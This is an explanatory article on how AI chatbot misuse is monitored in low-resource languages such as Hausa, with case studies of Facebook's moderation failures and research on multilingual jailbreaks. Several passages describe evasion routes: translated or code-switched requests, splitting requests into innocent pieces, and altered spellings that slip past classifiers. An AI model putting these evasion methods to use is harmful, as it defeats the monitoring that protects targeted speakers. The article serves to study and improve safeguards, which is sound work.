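# Monitoring misuse in languages that trust and safety teams cannot read

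## How is misuse of an AI model monitored, and where does language get in the way?

Misuse monitoring means finding and stopping people who use an AI service to do harm. The harms include fraud, malicious software, threats, child sexual abuse material and influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. At a company that runs a chatbot, the trust and safety team writes the usage rules, detects violations and acts on them. Users of a large chatbot send millions of messages a day, too many for any team to read, so software does most of the sorting and people review what it picks out.

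Much of that software works best in English. Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, is a useful example of what happens in other languages. It has over 120 million first-language speakers and another 80 million second-language speakers, according to *HausaNLP* (2025). Researchers nonetheless class it as a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, few test sets or few research institutions behind it.

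### One request, step by step

Suppose someone opens an account with a chatbot and asks, in Hausa, for fifty text messages made to look as if they come from a bank, to coax people into giving up their PINs. Two large developers have described what happens to requests like this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The details differ, but the stages are much the same.

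When a request reaches the model, the model may refuse it, as developers train it to do with harmful requests. Refusal depends on the language of the request, because the model has to connect a Hausa sentence with a rule about fraud. A model learns Hausa from the wide range of text in its early training, but the later training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests is mostly in English, as Mustafa and Wu explain in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (2026). So a model can be fluent enough to write the fifty messages and still apply the rule less reliably than it would in English. Among leading models with a published technical report, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted 20 with wide multilingual support, and only 5 whose developers reported safety training and adversarial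 testing in several languages.

AI developers monitor misuse with classifiers, programs that score a text as harmful or harmless under a policy. A language model that classifies another model's inputs and outputs is called a guard model. Anthropic runs several at once, each a version of Claude set up to detect one kind of violation. When one flags a text, the company can add instructions that steer the answer, stop the answer, or send the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that re-routes biology requests to a model with less ability in that field. If a user writes in Hausa and the model replies in Hausa, these measures depend on the classifiers scoring both texts correctly. If the user asks in Hausa for messages in English, the output classifier at least has an easier job, because the reply is in English.

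Some automatic checks don't require anyone to know Hausa. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images, so it works the same way whatever the language of the surrounding text. A blocklist of forbidden English phrases, however, won't catch a request in Hausa, so someone who knows Hausa has to write a Hausa list.

Companies also scan stored conversations. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each exchange and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that appears harmful only in aggregate. No user is waiting for an answer at this point, so a company can use a slower and stronger model. But if the summary of a Hausa conversation is in English, it is in effect a translation, and whatever it omits is lost to every later stage. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe a related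 problem in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. When they put English safety data through Google Translate, the translation softened harmful language, and human editors had to restore the harmful intent. They were translating into Hausa, while a monitor would be translating out of it, so their experience points to a risk for monitoring but does not show how large it is.

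Clustering compares conversations across many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a clustering tool at Anthropic that exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Grouping conversations by topic also requires a usable reading of the text, but account signals can be checked without one. Anthropic also compares unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical usage, and forty accounts that sign up within an hour and send requests at the same regular interval look odd in any language. Such signals can't establish misuse, because a Hausa-language school enrolling a class could produce much the same pattern. Someone would have to read the conversations to tell the school from a fraudster.

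Human reviewers assess flagged conversations. At OpenAI, trained staff consider a conversation in context, including what came before it and how the account has behaved over time. This stage depends most on knowing the language. A reviewer who cannot read Hausa has to work from a machine translation, which may lose the tone, slang or local reference that separates a scam from a warning about scams.

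Reviewers also come late in the process. In OpenAI's child-safety work, human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse", according to the company's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Under such a rule, a newly hired Hausa reader would never see the Hausa conversations that the classifier missed. Outside reports can also alert reviewers to misuse, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists them among the company's methods. But a conversation with a chatbot usually has no witness. The person who asked for scam messages will not report them, and the people who receive them cannot tell which company's model wrote them, if any did.

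The last step is action on the account, which can be a warning, a restriction or a ban, and sometimes extends to the same user's other accounts. Nobody needs to know Hausa to disable an account, but handling the appeal may require it, since the user has to explain what they meant and somebody has to judge the explanation. Anthropic's *Platform Security* reports that between July and December 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, which means about 4% of appeals succeeded. Totals like these cannot show whether speakers of some languages lose their accounts wrongly more often than others, or whether they appeal less because the process is harder for them.

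### A refusal rate is not a detection rate

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests in Hausa. The model declines 950 of them, a refusal rate of 95%, and the classifiers flag 200, a detection rate of 20%. Knowing one rate would not let anyone calculate the other.

A refused request still needs to be detected, because someone who gets a "no" in Hausa can reword the request, break it into innocent-looking pieces or try another company's model. If nothing flagged the attempt, the trust and safety team has no reason to look at the account. The reverse also happens, when a model writes the fifty messages, a classifier flags them afterwards, and the company bans a user who already has them. Tamkin and colleagues also distinguish detection from refusal, noting in a footnote that a miss by a classifier does not mean the user obtained a harmful answer, because the model may have refused.

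Published figures mostly concern refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model avoids helping with harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. These results exclude the real-time probes and offline monitoring that Anthropic uses in production, so they do not measure how well misuse is detected in those languages. They do not cover Hausa at all. The same document reports a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, so testing in West African languages is evidently possible.

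A high refusal rate can also hide a model's failure to understand the prompts. Lemofouet and colleagues gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured a refusal rate of 100%. But an automated judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low in linguistic quality, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the Hausa at all. On harmless prompts, its helpfulness score was only 0.256 out of 1. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report the same behaviour in other African languages and call it "incidental non-assistance". This protection disappears as models improve. A later version with better Hausa could comply with requests that its predecessor failed to understand, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier refusal rate.

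A classifier may correctly flag the bank messages and send them to a queue where nobody can tell whether the flag is right. Getting the model to refuse misuse, flagging it and judging the flags are separate tasks, and a company can do well at any one of them while failing at the other two.

### Recall, precision and F1

Researchers use a few standard measures to describe how well a monitor works. Suppose 100 of 10,000 Hausa conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 conversations. If 60 of those 80 are harmful, the other 20 are false positives, which are harmless items flagged as harmful.

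Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the system catches, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

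Suppose a weaker classifier flags only 10 of the same conversations, 9 of them harmful. Its precision is 0.90, higher than the first classifier's, but its recall is 0.09 and its F1 about 0.16. It looks excellent to reviewers who read only the flagged conversations, because nine in ten flags are right, but it missed 91 harmful conversations among the 9,990 that nobody read. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because nearly all the conversations are harmless and the classifier therefore labels over 99% of them correctly. A team can estimate precision by reading flagged conversations, but to estimate recall it also has to read a sample of the unflagged ones, which in Hausa requires people who know the language.

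Published scores for African languages are poor. Azime and colleagues tested guard models on prompts in ten languages, including Hausa, and nearly half of the models had an F1 of 53.1% or lower. The test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so random guessing would score about 50%. Their F1 is an average over the safe and unsafe classes, so it isn't quite the same measure as in the worked example, but the comparison with random guessing still holds.

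### What "low-resource" covers

Speaker numbers do not explain why a language is classified as low-resource. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, yet researchers commonly classify it that way. Mustafa and Wu clarify the term by distinguishing three kinds of scarcity.

Data scarcity, a shortage of text for training, directly weakens the model and its classifiers. *HausaNLP* reports that Hausa has few open datasets and that tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the units a model processes, works poorly for it.

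Evaluation scarcity is a shortage of tests made for a given language. With few tests in Hausa, for example, a company can't easily tell whether its classifier works well in that language. Of the 27 safety test sets in Mustafa and Wu's review, only 7 mainly target low-resource languages.

Institutional scarcity is a shortage of research centres, trained annotators and community members who help build the tests. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) notes that many institutions in Nigeria and Niger teach computer science and linguistics, but specialised courses in the computational processing of Hausa are still rare. Such courses would train many of the people who could write a Hausa test set or check a classifier's labels.

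A language can have training text, safety tests or reviewers without having all three. Bengali is short of data for a language of its size, but Bengali speakers have helped build safety and ethics test sets for it, which puts it ahead of most languages of sub-Saharan Africa on evaluation. Funding more training text would not by itself produce safety tests, and a language with tests may still lack reviewers.

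### Dialect, mixed languages and spelling

Even when a language has decent resources, they are mainly in its standard written form, which people do not use in chat. Hausa varies by dialect, and its speakers, like multilingual people elsewhere, also code-switch, mixing two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. *The first large scale collection of diverse Hausa language datasets* (2021) reports that some everyday Hausa vocabulary appears on social media but not in news or religious texts. A classifier trained on news would miss these words.

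Variation in script and spelling also complicates language identification, the automatic step that decides which language a text is in. Hausa is written in two scripts, the Latin-based Boko and the Arabic-based Ajami. Bengali and Hindi have their own scripts, but speakers often type them in Latin letters with no standard spelling, so one word may appear in several forms. If language identification labels a half-English Hausa message as English, the message may go to an English classifier without translation, and the mistake affects every later stage.

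There is evidence that informal language alone weakens safeguards. Mustafa and Wu cite IndoSafety, an Indonesian test set on which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

### Who is affected

Two groups have a stake in these gaps, and their interests conflict. The first is the languages' speakers, who get weaker protection when a model gives dangerous advice in their language or when a fraudster uses the model to write to them. They also suffer from false positives. Yoo, Yang and Lee, whose work Mustafa and Wu review, tested a filter that blocks text a model scores as improbable, on the theory that attacks look strange. It blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

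Outsiders also use a language as cover. They may know no Hausa, but they can translate a request from English, submit it, and translate the answer back. Mixing languages helps them too. In the same work by Yoo, Yang and Lee, switching languages within a sentence raised the success rate of attacks by 46.7% over attacks in English alone.

A company worried only about outsiders could treat every unfamiliar-looking text as suspect, which would harm the language's speakers. The two groups also write differently. An outsider's Hausa probably comes from a translation program and looks fairly standard, while a speaker's may be full of dialect, English words and improvised spelling. A test set translated from English prompts is closer to what outsiders write, so a good score on it is better evidence about misuse by outsiders than about misuse by speakers.

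## What went wrong when social media companies could not read their users' posts?

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, grew quickly in several countries where it employed almost nobody who could read users' posts. Journalists, United Nations investigators and consultants later examined the results in Myanmar, Ethiopia, and Israel and the Palestinian territories. The parts of its moderation system that failed are mostly ones an AI company also relies on, namely human readers, classifiers, machine translation and a channel for complaints.

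### Myanmar: few readers and two ways of storing text

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's people used the internet. Then the government opened the phone market, the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and phone operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. In 2014 Facebook's only reviewer who spoke Burmese, the main language, was a contractor in Dublin. By 2015 it had around four, or one for every 1.8 million of its 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the source of these figures, also found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims, especially the Rohingya minority. Some had been online for six years.

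At first, staff who read English reviewed posts from Myanmar at Facebook's outsourced centre in Manila. One former worker told Reuters that when the team got a hate speech case in a language they didn't understand, they said so and left Facebook to solve it.

Facebook's complaint system also had a language problem. Reviewers worked through a queue made up mostly of user reports rather than searching for hate speech themselves, but the reporting form was in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. Reports could fail even when users managed to file them. One activist reported a photograph of an aid worker in a post that called the aid worker a traitor to the nation, and Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photo but not the words above it.

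Volunteers caught some of the posts that companies could not read. In 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, credited the company's systems with catching inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six local groups wrote back: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Myanmar's government also reported posts, and Chris Tun, a consultant who acted as go-between, recalled having to translate them into English for the company.

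Machine translation could not replace reviewers who read the language. Reuters ran a Burmese post through the translation feature that Facebook offered its users. The post called for killing every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, in Myanmar, but the English version was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The translation lost both the threat and its target, and it was fluent enough that an English-speaking reviewer would have had no reason to ask for a second opinion. Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the example shows what a reviewer without Burmese would have seen, not how the detection software scored the post. Facebook turned the feature off for Burmese soon after Reuters published its article.

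Burmese text also reached the detection software in two incompatible forms. A computer stores each character as a number, and Unicode is the international standard that assigns the numbers. Most phones in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a font that uses Unicode's numbers for Burmese but assigns some of them to different characters and stores characters in a different order. For example, Burmese writers put the vowel sign *e* to the left of its consonant. Unicode stores the consonant first and the display software draws the vowel on the left, whereas Zawgyi stores the vowel first, as it appears on the screen. The syllable *ne* therefore has two stored forms. Each looks right on a phone with the matching font, but a search for one will not find the other. Zawgyi also has several numbers for different shapes of the same sign, which creates more stored forms.

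Nothing in a post marks whether its writer used Zawgyi or Unicode. A Zawgyi post would look like a string of improbable character sequences to a classifier trained on Unicode text, and a filter based on a list of forbidden words would miss many of them. Software can guess the encoding from the sequences that are common in each, but a short comment provides little evidence, and a lot of abuse is short. A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that the way Burmese fonts were rendered made it hard for the company's systems to identify slurs. In 2018 Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface option to new users. The following year two of its engineers, Nick LaGrow and Miri Pruzan, described a tool that detects Zawgyi and converts it to Unicode.

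By the time the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018, some 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown that began in August 2017. The mission called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective". Its members had themselves reported a post to Facebook that branded a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with them, under which commenters called for his death. They reported it four times, and each time Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. It came down weeks later, after they went through a contact at the company. The mission did not claim to know how much violence such posts had caused, and it called for an independent study of that question.

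Facebook also commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. When it was published in November 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By then it had hired 99 native speakers to review posts from Myanmar. It said that in the third quarter of 2018 its own systems found 63% of the hate speech it removed there before any user reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017.

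That figure is less informative than it seems because it is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech users posted. If users posted 10,000 hateful items and Facebook removed 1,000, of which its software found 630 first, the reported figure would be 63%, but recall, the share of all hateful items removed, would be 10%. A 2022 test by the campaign group Global Witness suggested that large gaps remained. The group submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing real examples of hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before they could run. Advertisements are reviewed separately from ordinary posts, so the test doesn't measure recall for posts, but the hate speech was blatant and Facebook had had four years to prepare for such cases.

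Better detection of words also produced false positives. In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained *kalar*, including harmless ones, because the word is also part of ordinary Burmese terms such as the name for chickpeas. Richard Allan, a vice president, admitted that year that the company had struggled to enforce the rule correctly because context was hard to judge.

The problem extended beyond Burmese. Around the time of Sri Lanka's anti-Muslim riots in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's largest language, according to Article One, a consultancy the company hired to look into the violence. APC, an international network of civil society groups, recounts the finding in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

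### Ethiopia: one country, several languages

Ethiopians speak more than 80 languages. Amharic and Tigrinya share a script but are separate languages, and Oromo, which has the most native speakers, uses Latin letters. A company that hires "for Ethiopia" may end up with staff who can read only one of the three. This mattered a great deal after war broke out in November 2020 between the federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray, because people posted about the war in all three languages.

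A 2020 staff review at Facebook found that the company had no automated classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two languages spoken in Ethiopia. The journalists Elizabeth Culliford and Brad Heath reported this from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked in 2021. At the time of the review, Facebook considered Ethiopia to be at high risk of violence.

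Meta said in November 2021 that it had reviewers for Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali, and software to detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo. It did not list such software for Tigrinya, the main language of the region where the war began. It also reported removing 92,000 items of hate speech in Ethiopia in six months, about 98% of them before any user complained. Like the similar figure for Myanmar, that percentage gives little indication of how much hate speech Meta missed. In June 2022 Global Witness and two partners submitted 12 advertisements containing violent hate speech in Amharic, and Facebook approved every one. After the company admitted the error, the group submitted two more, which Facebook also approved.

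Language does not explain everything that went wrong. In October 2021 Facebook users identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, as a Tigrayan, accused him of links to the Tigrayan party fighting the government, and called him a snake. On 3 November gunmen killed him outside his home. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down and the company did nothing, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). By his account, someone who understood the posts had told the company what they meant, which is what a classifier is supposed to do.

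Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion article critical of the company, argues instead that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing hateful posts because removals would have hurt its user engagement figures. Ethiopian organisations in Meta's "trusted partner" scheme, which lets local groups flag dangerous posts directly, complained that the company's replies were complacent. One recalled staff saying that they were not "arbiters of truth". If that is right, more Amharic readers would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on what they read.

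Abrham Meareg is suing Meta in Kenya. He filed the case in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International whom Facebook posts also targeted, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group. Kenyans.co.ke reports that they argue Facebook's recommendation system amplified violent posts, and that Meta took too little care in training its algorithms to spot dangerous posts and in hiring staff. They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

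Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025, as The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reported. Gathimba explains that the court did so because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed. Meta told the court that Sama, the contractor there, had stopped reviewing content in March 2023. The next hearing, on Meta's objection to new evidence, was set for 12 November 2026. Nearly four years after the filing, the court has yet to decide whether the company's conduct contributed to the killing.

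### Arabic and Hebrew: a classifier for one side

In Myanmar and Ethiopia the main complaint was that Facebook removed too little. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas and unrest in Jerusalem, it also removed too much. Meta again commissioned BSR, which published its findings in September 2022. BSR found that the company wrongly removed or restricted more posts per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and more often failed to act on posts that broke its rules in Hebrew than in Arabic.

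Much of the difference came from Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. If two people posted the same threat, one in each language, software would score the Arabic post within moments and might remove it, while the Hebrew post would stay up until somebody reported it. If both posts were harmless, only the Arabic writer would risk being wrongly flagged and receiving an account penalty that makes later posts harder to find. BSR found no intentional bias in the cases it examined, but it found that Meta's conduct had unequal effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

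The Arabic classifier was also weaker on some dialects than on others. Spoken Arabic varies so much that a Moroccan and a Palestinian may struggle to understand each other, yet Meta did not reliably send posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. Reviewers' decisions then served as training data, so the classifier could learn a moderator's misreading of a Palestinian idiom and repeat it thousands of times. BSR also identified Meta's rules on praising terrorist organisations as a cause. American law had shaped those rules, and they affected Palestinians more than Israelis. BSR also found that a contractor had put the hashtag for al-Aqsa, the mosque in Jerusalem, on a block list after confusing it with the name of an armed group.

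Meta built a Hebrew classifier in response. However, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was not using it on Instagram comments when war began in October 2023, because it lacked data. Meta's software normally hid comments it rated at least 80% likely to be hostile, but for Arabic comments in the Palestinian territories, the company lowered that threshold to 25%. With a lower threshold, the software hides more hostile comments and more harmless ones. That may be defensible in an emergency, but the additional mistakes affected people whose language the classifier already misjudged more often.

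### What moderators and users describe

Between 2024 and 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, studied how platforms moderate content in four languages or dialect groups: Maghrebi Arabic (spoken in north-west Africa), Swahili, Tamil and Quechua (spoken in the Andes). Its researchers surveyed and interviewed users and spoke to people who had worked as moderators. Studies like these cannot measure error rates, because people who feel wronged are more likely to talk about it and outsiders cannot check the removed posts. They are better evidence of how work reaches moderators and how users react.

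For Maghrebi Arabic, the researchers heard from moderators who had to judge posts from across the Arab world, including some in dialects they did not understand well. This is the routing problem that BSR described. A company that counts these moderators as "Arabic reviewers" would report good coverage and still have many posts that nobody on shift could interpret.

The Swahili study compared global platforms with JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site whose own local staff moderate it. Staff at a small local site can recognise a politician's nickname or a new slang term without asking anyone, but a government that wants a post removed can also reach them more easily.

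Some Maghrebi and Tamil speakers who thought platforms were removing their posts unfairly altered spellings, swapped letters or used emoji in place of sensitive words. The people who do this are often not the ones the classifier was built to catch, so wrongful removals can lead honest users to adopt evaders' tactics and make posts harder to classify. By contrast, the large platforms do little to moderate Quechua, and its speakers often switch to Spanish online. This leaves little Quechua text, which makes the language look like a low priority.

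### Meta's 2026 turn to AI moderation

Meta now plans to deal with its shortage of reviewers who can read users' languages by relying less on human reviewers. In March, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that over the next few years it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems and reduce its use of outside contractors. The affected contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Accenture ran the operation that employed most of Facebook's Burmese reviewers in 2018.

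Then, in May, Meta laid off 10% of its employees and called off planning for a second round in November, Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The roughly 8,000 people laid off included members of the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC. By November some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, employees told the *Guardian*, and one described what remained as "skeleton teams" (quoted in Heer, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, 2026).

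In June, the *Financial Times* reported that large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper also reported that Meta wanted the models to handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Critics, including APC, have described this as a plan to replace 90% of all moderation, which is broader than what the newspaper reported. Meta says that people will still write the policies, test the systems and decide appeals over disabled accounts.

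Meta's case for its new moderation systems rests partly on language. It says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can pick up regional slang and code words. The argument has some force, because Facebook never hired enough Burmese or Sinhala readers in time, and probably no company will hire enough for several hundred languages. A language model that reads Tigrinya moderately well is better than leaving posts unread. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has long pressed the company to do better in low-resource languages, and the board's co-chairs welcomed that prospect in Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*.

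The 98% figure is a share of internet users, but the co-chairs restated it as 98% of the languages spoken online. That would be a far bigger promise, because a fairly small number of languages accounts for most internet users. About six billion people are online, so the remaining 2% comes to some 120 million. Many people also speak more than one language, and a Quechua speaker who knows Spanish could count among the 98% even if the system cannot read Quechua. The system also "covers" a language if it produces any decision in it, even a wrong one.

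Meta also reports that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations, figures from a company statement that Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reproduces. An average can conceal a decline in small languages. Suppose that 95% of the test posts are in major languages and 5% in minor ones, and that human reviewers made mistakes at the same rate in both. If the AI makes 15% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 25% more in the minor ones, the overall change is:

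0.95 × (−15%) + 0.05 × (+25%) = −13%

These numbers are invented, but they match the published average exactly, so that average cannot rule out such a decline. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none by language.

According to the same document, Meta compares each system's judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers and lets the system make real decisions only once it consistently outperforms current methods. That rule is sensible for English, but in a language with no experienced reviewers Meta has nobody to compare the system with, and where the current method barely works, a poor system can outperform it. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Those decisions are scarcest in the languages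 that had the fewest reviewers. Where reviewers misjudged a dialect, as BSR found with Palestinian Arabic, the models may learn the same errors.

Employees who spoke to the *Guardian* said that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts, and that users find it harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake. Meta says users can still appeal. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise is consistent with what the employees said, but a group like this learns mainly of cases that people bring to it, so part of the increase could be due to the group becoming better known. The count also doesn't include which languages the accounts used.

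So both sides could be right about different languages. AI may well have improved moderation in languages where Meta had nothing and worsened it in those where it dismissed good reviewers. The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked Meta to publish how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones. Similar results for each language would do much to settle the dispute.

### What carries over to AI services

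The failure that applies most directly to AI companies is that every safeguard depends on people who can read the language. Without them, a company has no reliable labels for training a classifier and no one to notice mistranslations. Meta's experience with Arabic also shows that covering only some languages can create an unfairness that covering none would not. If an AI company builds a fraud classifier for only one of two neighbouring languages, speakers of that language will bear all the false bans while fraudsters using the other continue. AI companies face a milder version of the Zawgyi problem, because most text now uses Unicode and the remaining variation is mostly in script and spelling.

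Social media companies had a great advantage because outsiders could see the problem. Activists in Myanmar complained to Facebook from 2013 on, reporters collected the posts, and Global Witness could submit test advertisements and see the result. Facebook was slow to act, but it could hardly claim not to know. Outsiders can't see chatbot conversations, so an AI company that waits for complaints before hiring people who can read the language, as Facebook did, might never receive any.

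A chatbot provider can see things that Facebook did not. A hateful post arrives on a platform finished, with no sign of who planned it or how many more are coming. Someone who asks a chatbot for fifty versions of that post, each in the voice of a different villager, reveals the plan to the provider before anyone else reads the posts. The provider can act on that at once, or later if it keeps the conversation. However, some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers send the provider no prompts. Having the text is not enough in any case, since Facebook had every Burmese post on its servers for years but could not read them.

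A private chat has no close equivalent to a recommendation system. Much of the case against Meta in Kenya concerns how Facebook spread posts to people who had not asked for them. A chatbot's reply, by contrast, goes to one person, and any wider harm depends on what that person does with it.

Social media companies and language model developers also reach speakers of a new language in different ways. Facebook could have hired Burmese reviewers before it translated its interface into Burmese, or when phone operators began offering Facebook free, because both were visible steps into a new market. People can use a language model in Burmese or Hausa from the day it is released, whether or not the developer decided to serve them.

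## Do AI models refuse harmful requests equally well in every language?

OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages such as Zulu than in English, according to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). *All Languages Matter* (2023) reported that all four models it tested were less safe outside English, and *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that replies in low-resource languages were also less relevant to the request.

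AI models in general no longer follow the pattern of refusing harmful requests less reliably in lower-resource languages, though many people still describe the problem this way. For example, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues write in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages like Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. Even in 2024, the pattern didn't fit every model. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) compared five leading models in the European Union's 24 official languages and found that harmful requests succeeded more often in the lower-resource ones for only two, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that merely translating a single request has become mostly ineffective as a jailbreak.

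The differences between models are now large. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test in four languages including English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got a perfect score of 1.00 both in English and overall. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. A quarter of the full set is English, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three languages. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored slightly better on the full set than in English. The perfect scores are little evidence of how well those models refuse harmful requests in languages outside the test, such as Hausa.

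### Separating the causes of a failure

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 5% of English prompts and 10% of the same prompts in Swahili. The failure rates alone don't show why. The model's safety training may be weaker in Swahili, Swahili may be harder for all models, or a few badly translated prompts may account for the whole difference.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, from a table of which pupils got which questions right. Here the pupils are AI models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe reply counts as a right answer.

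The researchers took 315 prompts in ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million replies. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the replies.

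Their equation for the probability of a safe reply is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general robustness, and δ, an adjustment for how that model does in one particular language
- β, how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
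- γ, how much harder the language makes things for every model and every prompt
- τ, how much harder this one prompt is in this one language, once the other terms have had their say
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

Suppose a model has θ = 2, a prompt has β = 0.5, and α is 1. In English, the probability of a safe reply is σ(1.5), or about 82%. If Swahili has γ = 0.3 and the prompt has τ = 1.2 in Swahili, with no adjustment for the model, the probability is σ(0), or 50%. According to the equation, four-fifths of the extra difficulty in Swahili is specific to that prompt, so someone should check its translation before concluding from the 32-point drop that the model needs more safety training in Swahili.

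The data alone can't determine all these quantities, because a low score in Swahili could come from a high γ or from a high τ on every prompt. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed about equally hard in all ten languages, and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero. They then refitted the statistical model using each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English. The ranking of AI models barely changed. The list of the 100 prompts with the largest τ changed more, and any two versions shared about 55 prompts on average. The broad results are therefore more reliable than any claim about a particular prompt.

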